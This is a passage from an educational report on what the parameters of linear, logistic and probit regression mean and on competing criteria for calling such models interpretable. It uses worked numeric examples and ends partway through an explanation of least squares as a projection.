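# Interpretable base models: what the parameters of linear, logistic and probit regression mean, and where that meaning fails

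## Features, coefficients and what a base model is

Linear, logistic and probit regression are statistical methods that predict an outcome from a set of measurements. They multiply each measurement by its own fixed number and add up the products. In linear regression, the sum is the prediction, such as an exam grade. Logistic and probit regression convert the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a graduate school admits an applicant. Doctors use logistic regression to score how severe an injury is, and economists use both logistic and probit regression to study choices between two options. Writers on machine learning often describe these models as ones a person can understand by reading the numbers in them.

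### The parts of a model

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define it as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given parameters determined by earlier measurements. Newton's law of gravity and a large neural network both fit this definition. Statisticians often mean something wider. Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, say the word has far too many meanings, and they start from a joint probability distribution over the data and the parameters. This distribution describes the scatter of real outcomes as well as the prediction at their centre.

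Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a small example with real data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. An imaginary researcher wants to predict a pupil's mathematics grade from the same pupil's grade in Portuguese. The fitted model is

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × x1

where x1 is the Portuguese grade minus its average, 12.55. The input x1 is a feature, meaning one measured input of the model. The number 0.77 that multiplies it is its coefficient, or weight. The intercept, 10.46, is the prediction when every feature equals zero, which here means a pupil with an average Portuguese grade. A pupil two points above that average gets a prediction of 10.46 + 0.77 × 2 = 12.00. Had the researcher not subtracted the average first, the same line would have an intercept of about 0.80, the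 prediction for a pupil who scored zero in Portuguese. The predictions would not change at all, so even in the simplest case the meaning of a parameter depends on how someone has coded the features.

Further features add further terms. Molnar, in *Linear Regression*, a textbook chapter, describes the prediction as a weighted sum of the features, and the whole sum, intercept included, is the linear predictor:

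z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bkxk

Real grades do not fall exactly on the line, so the equation for the outcome also includes an error term, the difference between the actual grade and the linear predictor.

The correlation between two measurements is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely their values follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is near 1 when high values of one go with high values of the other, near −1 when high values of one go with low values of the other, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend.

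Fitting a model means choosing its intercept and coefficients. Least squares finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed outcomes. Maximum likelihood finds the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. Linear regression normally uses least squares, while logistic and probit regression use maximum likelihood.

### From a sum to a probability

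Software will fit a straight line to a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0 without raising an error, but the line can predict values below 0 or above 1, which cannot be probabilities. Molnar's companion chapter, *Logistic Regression*, shows this with a simulated example that predicts a tumour's type from its size. Adding two data points to the example also moves the line so far that 0.5 is no longer a sensible cutoff between the types.

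The solution is to convert probability to a scale with no minimum or maximum. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is 1.39. They are symmetric around a probability of 0.5. A table in UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* lists log-odds of 0 for a probability of 0.5 and −1.39 for 0.2. At 0.999 the log-odds are about 6.9, and they grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

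The weighted sum z and the log-odds of a probability p can both take any real value. Logistic regression sets them equal: ln(p/(1 − p)) = z. Exponentiating both sides gives p/(1 − p) = e^z, and solving for p gives p = e^z/(1 + e^z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the sigmoid, or logistic, function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1.

Probit regression uses a different S-shaped curve, the normal distribution function Φ. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of z. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to z = 0.84, because 80 per cent of the area lies to the left of 0.84.

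| Model | Equation | Meaning of the linear predictor z |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | y = b0 + b1x1 + … + bkxk + error | the expected outcome |
| Logistic regression | p = sigmoid(b0 + b1x1 + … + bkxk) | the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| Probit regression | p = Φ(b0 + b1x1 + … + bkxk) | the point on the standard bell curve with a share p to its left |

The link function maps the expected outcome to the linear predictor. In linear regression it leaves the expected outcome unchanged, and in logistic regression it is the log-odds. In probit regression it is the inverse of Φ (Charles University, *Probit regression*).

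UCLA fits a logistic regression to data on 200 students, 49 of them in an honours class, to predict membership of the class from a mathematics score. The fitted equation is z = −9.794 + 0.1563 × score, where z is the log-odds of membership. A student with 54 points has z = −1.35 and a probability of 0.206, and a student with 55 points has a probability of 0.232. The extra point adds 0.1563 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.1563, about 1.17. This factor is called the odds ratio. With the logistic link, the odds ratio is the same at every score, but the gain in probability varies. It is 2.7 percentage points between 54 and 55 and 1.6 between 75 and 76.

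The other model, in UCLA's *Probit regression*, predicts admission to graduate school for 400 applicants from their entrance-test score, undergraduate grades and whether they attended a top undergraduate college. The first applicant in the file has a linear predictor of −0.771, which gives an admission probability of Φ(−0.771) = 0.220. The sigmoid would give 0.316 for the same linear predictor. The probability therefore depends on the link as well as the linear predictor, and logistic and probit coefficients are not directly comparable because they have different units.

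Once rescaled, the logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, notes that they closely resemble each other for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and that a suitable adjustment makes them almost coincide, which he calls "a sheer algebraic coincidence". The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic function in the nineteenth century to describe population growth. Charles Bliss, an entomologist, introduced "probit", short for probability unit, in the 1930s for studies of how organisms respond to doses. The statistician Joseph Berkson proposed the logistic curve for the same purpose in 1944 and coined "logit" by analogy, to some derision. Part of the objection was that the probit rested on an explanation, in which each organism has its own tolerance and tolerances follow a bell curve, whereas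 the logit had none. Since the two models' predictions hardly differed, the dispute was over what the parameters stood for.

### What a base model is

"Base model" has no agreed definition. In work on large language models, it means the model before any training to follow instructions, as in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). In ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models, the base models are the individual models. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes a version called stacking, in which one trains several models in any way and then combines their predictions by linear regression. The base models may be opaque, and the interpretable part is the regression that combines them, which is not a base model in this sense.

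In this report, a base model is a simple parametric model that people consider readable as it stands, whether they use it alone or as the readable part of a larger system. "Parametric" means that a fixed number of parameters determines the model, however much data it is fitted to. Bürkner and colleagues contrast this with non-parametric models, whose number of parameters grows with the data. Linear, logistic and probit regression are all base models. Whether such a model is readable depends on the criteria one applies and on the data.

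The base model's more familiar role is as a complete model used on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classifies linear and logistic regression as intrinsically interpretable, along with relatives such as the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.

Other designs use base models as parts of a larger system. In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) built a system in which an assignment module sends each case to a single "expert", and the experts can be linear models. On 15 tabular and time-series datasets, it was more accurate than single interpretable models and comparable with leading neural networks. The chosen expert's equation then describes exactly how the system computed that prediction. But if the assignment module is a neural network, a reader can follow the calculation without knowing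 why the case went to that expert.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) reviews contextualized models, in which a neural network reads a case's context, such as an image or text, and outputs the parameters of a downstream model for that case. Personalized disease models are one application. If the downstream model is linear, its coefficients can differ from patient to patient, so each set of coefficients describes the function for only one context.

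### The fitted function and the world behind the data

A reader who sees the coefficient 0.77 may want to know how the fitted function behaves, that is, how much the predicted mathematics grade rises when the Portuguese grade in the formula goes up by one point. Or the reader may want to know about the world that produced the data, in this case how language skill and mathematical skill are related among these pupils. Many disagreements about whether linear models are readable come from confusing these two questions.

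The fitted line's slope is exactly 0.77, and would be even if someone had invented the data. As a claim about the world, 0.77 is an estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, which is valid only if the modelling assumptions hold, including that the relation is a straight line. They also report that a neural network with all the available features cut the mean squared error on unseen pupils from 16.0 to 8.9. The one-feature line evidently misses a lot, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra features from that of the network's more flexible form.

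They call the two purposes model audit and scientific inference. They hold that people can draw scientific conclusions directly from the parameters only when the model is "elementwise representational", meaning that each variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the phenomenon. A neural network's weights generally do not meet this condition, but a linear model's coefficients can if the modeller chooses features sparingly and with background knowledge. A regression on whatever columns a database happens to contain has the same form but does not justify the same conclusions. Even in a carefully built model, the coefficients describe associations unless further assumptions justify a causal interpretation.

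Gambhir and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics, between a model's structure and its scientific content. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1.0 instead of its measured value. By the same reasoning, a linear model with badly wrong coefficients is as easy to read as one with good ones. Bürkner and colleagues expect models in most quantitative sciences to be wrong to a non-negligible degree, but still useful if they capture relevant aspects of reality.

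Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the two readings can disagree for linear models. They used health-survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Changing body mass index changes no prediction, so it has no importance in the function. But it correlates with features the model uses, so knowing it changes the prediction one should expect. Chen and colleagues divided predictions among the features using two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. One version follows the function and gave body mass index no share. For a linear model, it reduces to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The other follows the correlations in the data and gave body mass index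 a share.

Which is better depends on the purpose, they argue, and they tested this on two cases. For a bank's loan decisions, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, then let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The ranking that follows the function lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. The test favours that ranking almost by construction, because the score is the model's own output, and it does not show whether the applicants would repay more often. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused the loan still needs the ranking that follows the function.

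In the other case, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes both ways. This time the ranking that follows the correlations recovered more of the true 40. The lasso tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a gene with a coefficient of zero can still be one of the causes. With the elastic net, whose penalty shares weight among correlated features, the coefficients reflected those correlations better.

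## Criteria for calling a model interpretable

People who call a regression interpretable may mean that a person can compute its predictions by hand, that each coefficient has a clear meaning, or that statisticians understand how the fitting works. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls them simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and treats all three as forms of transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works. He also found that machine-learning papers use the word "interpretable" for several distinct ideas, often without defining it. Explanations of a finished model, such as a written justification of a prediction, are separate from transparency because they can be useful without showing how the model works.

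### Simulating, decomposing and fitting

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Consider an invented logistic regression that predicts whether a borrower will default from three yes-or-no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

z = −3.00 + 1.05 × late payment + 0.98 × high debt + 0.52 × new account

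In the logistic regression, a borrower with a late payment and a new account has z = −1.43. Many people can do that sum in their heads, but converting it to a default probability, 1/(1 + e^1.43) ≈ 0.19, takes a calculator or a table. Probit regression also needs a table, for Φ. Linear regression is the easiest of the three to simulate because its prediction is the sum itself.

A linear model with 500 features takes 500 multiplications and 500 additions per prediction, or about 83 minutes by hand at five seconds a step. Lipton grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that the threshold cannot be very high. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 11 parameters,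 against 501 for the linear model. The comparison is a little unfair, since such a small network would rarely do the job of a 500-feature model, but it shows that simulatability depends on size as well as on the type of model.

Lipton also notes that a large model can need little work for one prediction. A decision tree may be huge, yet each prediction follows a single path through it. A linear model normally uses every weight, but it can skip features that are zero. If the features count 500 different words, a text that contains 12 of them needs only 12 products.

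Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The weights of a linear model can describe how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome, but only if the features mean something, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Lipton warns that the weights can be fragile even when the features are clear. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, because these are correlated with vaccination.

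FICO trains its credit-scoring models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The inputs are indicators for ranges of quantities such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Each has a plain name, so the model looks decomposable. But borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same, which does not make them better able to repay. A reader who knows exactly how a weight changes the score can therefore still misjudge a borrower's ability to repay.

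Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is fitted. In least squares, the total error is a bowl-shaped function of the coefficients, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The likelihoods of logistic and probit regression have no false peaks either. Lipton's claim that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets, has exceptions. With 500 features and 300 observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. In logistic regression, if a feature separates the two outcomes perfectly, the likelihood keeps rising as its coefficient grows and never reaches a maximum. Still, statisticians know when these failures occur, whereas Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep-learning methods would work on a new problem.

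He uses these distinctions to argue that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have many features and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. Modellers often need engineered features to match a network's accuracy, while the network can work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognize. In his own work on clinical records, linear models approached the performance of a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, only with a loss of decomposability.

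The argument holds for inputs, but decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and the weights inside a deep network have no stated meaning even when its inputs are familiar. In a 500-feature linear model, unlike in a deep network, raising feature 7 by one unit changes the prediction by the same amount for every input. Lipton similarly notes that moving one pixel can produce a very different saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence a network's output, whereas a linear model describes a global relationship.

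### Whether a coefficient keeps its meaning

Bürkner and colleagues judge a model's interpretability mainly by what its parameters mean. A coefficient in a linear regression describes the relationship between a feature and the outcome with the other features held constant. They consider this clear to an analyst with some statistical knowledge, provided that the units make sense. But the coefficient has this meaning only inside the model, whereas a physicist can say what the mass in a model of an oscillating object is without mentioning the model. Holding the other features constant may also be impossible if they are correlated. For this reason, Bürkner and colleagues find the joint contribution of even four or five features highly challenging to interpret unless the features are independent.

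They argue that a non-linear link makes a model harder to interpret. Their example is the logarithmic link, under which effects that add on the log scale multiply the outcome. People find exponential growth hard to grasp, so only the sign of a coefficient remains easy to read. The links in logistic and probit regression are also monotonic, so a positive coefficient always means that the probability rises with the feature.

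How much a reader can learn from a coefficient's size depends on the link. In logistic regression, a one-unit increase in a feature with coefficient 0.5 always multiplies the odds by about 1.65. In probit regression, the factor depends on the starting point. The same increase raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.691 if z starts at 0, which multiplies the odds by 2.2, and from 0.977 to 0.994 if z starts at 2, which multiplies them by 3.7. The claim that only the sign is interpretable is therefore fair for a reader who wants probabilities, but too strong for one who is comfortable with odds and has a logistic model. Coefficients can be compared with each other under either link. In the loan model, 1.05 and 0.98 are close, so a late payment and high debt raise a given borrower's probability of default by nearly the same amount.

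Someone can know what each parameter means and still be unable to foresee what the model will do. Bürkner and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, a model of population growth that is not a regression, despite its name. It computes the next population as ρ × y × (1 − y), where y is the current population and ρ is a growth rate. The meaning of ρ, the only parameter, is plain, yet the predictions can become chaotic when ρ is between about 3.57 and 3.83. They also mention a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany with 34 free parameters. Each one, such as the infection rate, makes sense on its own, but their combined effect on the daily case count is not obvious. The predictions of linear regression are much easier to foresee, because the combined effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects.

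### Sparsity and point scores

A sparse model uses few features. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues treated interpretability as a constraint on fitting in a 2022 survey, and Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, adapt their formula. One chooses the model that minimizes

average prediction error + C × interpretability penalty

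subject to any fixed requirements on its form. The number C sets how much accuracy one will give up for a more readable model. The lasso is a case of this, with the sum of the absolute coefficients as the penalty. Sparsity is only one possible constraint, and Rudin and colleagues also list decomposability and monotonicity, which means that the prediction moves in one direction as a feature rises.

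Counting features is easy when the unused ones have coefficients of exactly zero. Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions about the parameters, often pull coefficients close to zero without reaching it. For this case, Bürkner and colleagues describe counting an effective number of coefficients. For certain priors, the estimate of coefficient k equals (1 − κₖ) times its maximum likelihood estimate, where the shrinkage factor κₖ lies between 0 and 1. The effective number is the sum of 1 − κₖ over all coefficients. If 490 of 500 coefficients have κ = 0.99 and the other ten have κ = 0.05, the effective number is 490 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.95 = 14.4. Bürkner and colleagues consider such a fitted model much more interpretable than the original 500-feature model. A reader who ignores the 490 small terms should still check that they don't add up to something large.

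Gambhir and colleagues set parameter values aside when they judge interpretability, except for special values such as zero. They also compare interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest full description of a model. A dense 500-feature model takes 501 numbers to write down, while a sparse one needs only its non-zero coefficients and the names of their features.

Point scores simplify the arithmetic as well. Dividing the three weights of the loan model by 0.5 and rounding gives 2 points for a late payment, 2 for high debt and 1 for a new account. The log-odds are then −3 + 0.5 × score, and a short table replaces the sigmoid:

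| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The earlier borrower scores 3 and gets a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.19. Over all eight possible borrowers, rounding changes the probability by at most about 1.2 percentage points. The change is this small because the three weights happen to lie near multiples of 0.5, and it would be larger for other models. With the rounded weights, nobody needs a calculator. FICO's indicator variables can be treated similarly, since each range of the debt ratio has its own weight and the reader adds up the weights of the ranges that apply.

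Laub and colleagues report Rudin's definition of a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. By that definition, even the three-feature loan model would be a black box if the bank kept the weights secret.

### Requirements set by the field and the reader

Laub and colleagues think that no single definition will suit every field. They define an interpretable pricing model for insurance as one that follows domain-specific requirements, so that people can easily understand cause and effect within the model. They list six:

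- an exact description of how each feature affects the output
- a clear description of which features interact and how
- a ranking of the features by importance
- sparsity
- monotonicity where actuaries expect it
- smoothness, so that small changes in a feature don't cause jumps in price

A linear regression with a few features and no interaction terms meets most of these criteria automatically. Ranking the features by importance takes some extra work because coefficients in different units are not comparable. Laub and colleagues measure importance by the variance of each feature's contribution, which for a linear term is the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature. Monotonicity also needs a check because a linear effect always goes in one direction, but that direction may be wrong. For example, actuaries expect drivers with a worse claims record to pay more, and a fitted coefficient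 could imply the opposite.

The definition does not require anyone to understand every parameter, which is its main difference from the approach of Bürkner and colleagues. Laub and colleagues use the definition to justify a model that gives each feature, and each selected pair of features, its own small neural network or a grid of values. An actuary can read the resulting curves and heatmaps and ignore the network weights. The model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons on synthetic and real insurance data. Those comparisons measured accuracy, not whether actuaries understand the curves, so the claim that they do is based on the model's structure.

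Their phrase "cause and effect" refers to the path from input to prediction and does not mean that a feature causes claims in the world. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) treat causality as separate from interpretability, a further property to verify along with fairness and privacy.

Interpretability depends on the reader as well as the field. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adopt Lipton's three levels of transparency but define explainability relative to an audience, because the same details can be clear to one group and useless to another. An odds ratio may be routine for an epidemiologist and meaningless to a borrower whose loan was refused. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that understanding is hard to measure objectively,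 which is one reason for studies that test people directly.

Gambhir and colleagues likewise regard interpretability as user-defined and dependent on the problem. They call the structural side "interpretability" and the link to scientific knowledge "explainability", and they think simple linear models may have both. A claimed discovery in physics needs both, but a model that only has to reproduce a slow simulation faster can be opaque inside, provided that scientists know from the physics where it is valid.

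### Formal definitions

If interpretability depends on the user, a formal definition has to include the user. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, do this with a condition they call inference equivariance. There are two routes from an input to an answer in the user's own terms. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user reason from there. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always end at the same answer. With m for the model, h for the user's reasoning and τ for the translation, the condition is

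τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

In one example, a model receives two yes-or-no features of a picture that shows either a 0 or a 1. The features translate as "is a one" and "is red", and the output translates as "is even". For a picture with both features at 0, the model returns 1, meaning even. A user who learns that the digit is not a one infers that it is a zero and also answers "even".

Any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. Interpretability also comes in degrees, since the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. Whether a model counts as interpretable also depends on the translation. A loan officer who only wants to know whether default is more likely than not needs just the sign of z, so the logistic and probit models are no harder for her than a linear one. A colleague who needs the probability must also convert z into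 one.

Checking the condition case by case becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Three yes-or-no features give 8 possible inputs, and 500 give about 3 × 10^150. Barbiero and colleagues show that fewer checks are needed if a smaller set of concepts keeps all the information relevant to the output. For a 500-feature linear model with only ten non-zero coefficients, this leaves 2^10 = 1,024 cases. Knowing the form of the model can also reduce the number of checks. Two linear functions of 500 features that agree at 501 suitably chosen inputs agree everywhere, so a user who reasons linearly about a model known to be linear needs only 501 checks.

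The definition sets no limit on the user's effort. Barbiero and colleagues present it as a formal version of an earlier idea, that a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results, but the equation covers only correctness. A dense 500-feature model can therefore meet the definition if the user is patient and has a computer. Barbiero and colleagues are stricter than most in saying that a fully interpretable linear model with normally distributed errors must let users change a coefficient or the error variance and still find that the two routes agree.

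*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time or computing ability. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in a way the user can reason about.

A model and a user agree on a concept when they order objects by it in the same way. For "size", any change that makes an object larger in the user's judgement must also raise the model's value. One test of this used the concept "red" and three models that process both images and text, CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2. The models compared copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. They mostly disagreed with one another and often with the true order, and the answers of Moondream2 and Qwen2 also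 depended on which image came first. If a linear regression took its "red" feature from such a model, the coefficient would look readable, but the feature would not measure redness.

The third requirement becomes an equation that depends on the user. For one who can handle linear functions, it is that the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ (f(c + δ) + f(c − δ))

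A straight line satisfies this equation for every c and δ. For f(c) = c², the average of f(c − δ) and f(c + δ) is c² + δ², so the quadratic fails. In logistic regression, the log-odds satisfy the equation but the probabilities do not. For example, when the log-odds z are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.953, which average 0.842, while the probability at z = 2 is 0.881.

Linear functions satisfy the third requirement, but in the 2026 paper's comparison of methods, regression meets none of the three. The entry cites David Cox's 1958 paper on binary outcomes, so it means logistic regression, and the mark stands for "not considered". Barbiero and colleagues argue that a regression takes its features as given, so nothing in it ensures that they match the user's concepts, which the other two requirements refer to. This objection is decisive when the features are raw pixels, but when a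 teacher reads a model of school grades, the features already are the user's concepts, and the regression can meet all three requirements.

They also reject sparsity as a universal requirement, citing Rudin's own remark that it helps in some domains and not in others. Their third requirement still limits size in practice. Their example is a rule with a thousand conditions, which no human could process. They examined Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, and found that its next-word predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 concepts. They write that even 500 are difficult for a person to inspect, but restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

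Barbiero and colleagues reported in 2025 that Kevin Murphy, who wrote a 2023 textbook on probabilistic machine learning, claims that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. Barbiero and colleagues disagree with him less than this suggests, because they say that their own definition is not universal. The 2026 paper compares choosing requirements to choosing postulates in geometry, where different postulates give different but consistent geometries. Mathematics can then determine whether a model meets a given user's requirements, but not which user to consider, so Murphy's claim holds on that point.

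### Three models under the same criteria

The verdicts below assume that every feature has a clear meaning, that the features are roughly uncorrelated and that the models contain no interaction terms.

| Criterion | Linear, 3 features | Logistic, 3 features | Linear, 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, by hand | Yes, with a calculator or point score | No |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes, with weights in log-odds | Yes, one weight at a time |
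| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes, unless the features separate the outcomes perfectly | Yes, with at least 501 suitable observations |
| Coefficient easy to read | Sign and size | Sign; size as an odds ratio | Sign and size, but the total is hard to grasp |
| Sparsity | Yes | Yes | No, unless most weights are zero |
| Insurance requirements | Yes, if the effects go in the expected direction | Yes, on the same condition | No, because it is not sparse |
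| Inference equivariance | Yes, for a user who can do the sum | Yes, most easily if the user needs only a yes or no | Yes, for a user with a computer |
| Standard Interpretable Model | Yes, if the user shares the concepts | Yes, if the user also reasons in log-odds | No, for a user with limited time |

The logistic model does worse than the linear one only where the reader wants to work with probabilities directly. For the 500-feature model, the result depends on whether a criterion concerns one part of the model or all of it. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model penalizes a certain postcode needs one coefficient and can ignore the other 499, but a doctor who wants to check a risk estimate at the bedside needs the whole sum. Inference equivariance and the Standard Interpretable Model give different results in this case because only the latter limits the user's time.

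A model's interpretability depends as much on whether its features are meaningful as on how many it has. If the three features of the small linear model were unnamed outputs of a neural network, a person could still compute every prediction by hand, but the model would no longer be decomposable and would fail the Standard Interpretable Model's first requirement.

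## Linear regression as a plane and as a projection

A fitted linear regression can be drawn in two ways. In feature space, each feature is an axis, each observation is a point, and the model is a flat surface. In data space, each observation is an axis, each feature is an arrow, and the predictions are the linear combination of the features closest to the outcome. The first picture shows how a coefficient affects a prediction, while the second shows how least squares determines the coefficient and why it depends on which other features are in the model.

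An invented example with four pupils is small enough to work by hand in both spaces. The feature x1 is a pupil's weekly hours of private tuition, x2 is weekly hours of homework, and y is a test mark, all relative to the average of the four pupils. Least squares gives the model

predicted mark = 2x1 + 1x2

with an intercept of zero.

| Pupil | x1 (tuition) | x2 (homework) | y (mark) | Prediction | Error |
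|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

### The plane

If hours of tuition and homework are the two horizontal axes and each prediction is plotted as a height, the predictions form a tilted plane. One more hour of tuition, with homework fixed, raises the prediction by 2 marks from any starting point, and one more hour of homework likewise raises it by 1. Each coefficient is therefore the plane's slope along one axis, and the intercept is the plane's height at the origin, where both features are zero. With one feature the plane becomes a line, and with more than two it becomes a hyperplane, but the coefficients are still slopes and the intercept is still the height at the origin.

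The coefficients also form a vector, w = (2, 1), which points in the direction of steepest ascent. A step of length 1 at an angle θ to w changes the prediction by |w| cos θ, where |w| = √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 is the length of w. This change is largest when θ = 0, so the prediction rises fastest when we add half an hour of homework for every hour of tuition. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the predicted mark by about 2.24, compared with 2 for a step along the tuition axis.

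Points with the same prediction lie on a straight contour line. If two points on a contour differ by d1 hours of tuition and d2 hours of homework, then 2d1 + d2 = 0, so w is perpendicular to the line between them. For example, a pupil could replace two hours of homework with one of tuition and keep the same predicted mark. Duke University's lecture notes *Linear Predictors, Part 1* (2022) give the perpendicularity argument for any number of features.

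The contours describe the same trade-offs in any units, but the direction of steepest ascent depends on the units. If homework is measured in minutes, its coefficient is 1/60 and w becomes (2, 1/60). The steepest path then adds half a second of homework for each hour of tuition, because a step of length 1 along the homework axis is now a minute instead of an hour. The direction of w is meaningful only if one unit of each feature is a comparable amount.

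The least-squares plane is also the average of the four planes that each pass exactly through the marks of three of the four pupils. Their tuition slopes are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2, and their homework slopes are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average 1. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) gives the general result, known as Jacobi's theorem. Least-squares coefficients are always a weighted average of the coefficients that fit subsets of the data exactly, and subsets with more widely spread feature values get more weight. In this example the four weights are equal.

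### The projection

Data space has one axis per pupil, so the marks y = (−2.5, −2.5, 1.5, 3.5) are a single arrow in four dimensions. Tuition and homework are arrows too, and so is the column (1, 1, 1, 1) that the intercept multiplies. The intercept and coefficients scale these three arrows, which are then added together, and the points that can be reached this way form their span. The actual marks lie outside the span. The sum of squared errors is the squared distance between the marks and the predictions, so least squares gives the point in the span closest to the marks. This point is the projection of y, where a perpendicular dropped from y meets the span.

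Two arrows are perpendicular when their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is zero. The errors (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) have an inner product of zero with the tuition column, the homework column and the column of ones. The inner product with the column of ones is the sum of the errors, so the errors average zero whenever the model has an intercept.

These conditions are enough to find the coefficients. Since every column averages zero here, the intercept is zero and two equations remain:

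x1 · (y − b1x1 − b2x2) = 0, which gives 4b1 + 2b2 = 10

x2 · (y − b1x1 − b2x2) = 0, which gives 2b1 + 2b2 = 6

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2b1 = 4, so b1 = 2 and b2 = 1. The two equations are called the normal equations, and each additional feature adds another.

The errors are perpendicular to the predictions, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of y, 27, is the sum of 26 for the predictions and 1 for the errors. The model therefore accounts for 26/27, or 96 per cent, of the variation in marks. The theorem also shows that no other coefficients give a smaller squared error. For example, the predictions from b1 = 2.5 and b2 = 0 are a squared distance of 1 from the projection, so their squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

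The projection is always a single point, and the coefficients are the multiples of the feature vectors that add up to it. If one feature is an exact combination of the others, many sets of coefficients give the same point. The usual convention, mentioned in Duke University's notes, is then to choose the coefficient vector with the smallest length. If the features are only nearly dependent, the solution is unique but unstable, which a later section examines.

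### Isolating one feature

If one ignores homework and regresses the marks on tuition alone, the slope is 2.5 instead of 2. For a feature that averages zero, the slope is (x · y)/(x · x), here 10/4. This is the marginal association between tuition and marks. The coefficient of 2 in the full model is the partial coefficient, the slope for tuition with homework held fixed. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem describes exactly how least squares obtains the partial coefficient, in two steps:

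1. Regress x1 on the other features and keep the residual r, the part of x1 that they do not predict.
2. Regress y on r. The slope is the partial coefficient of x1.

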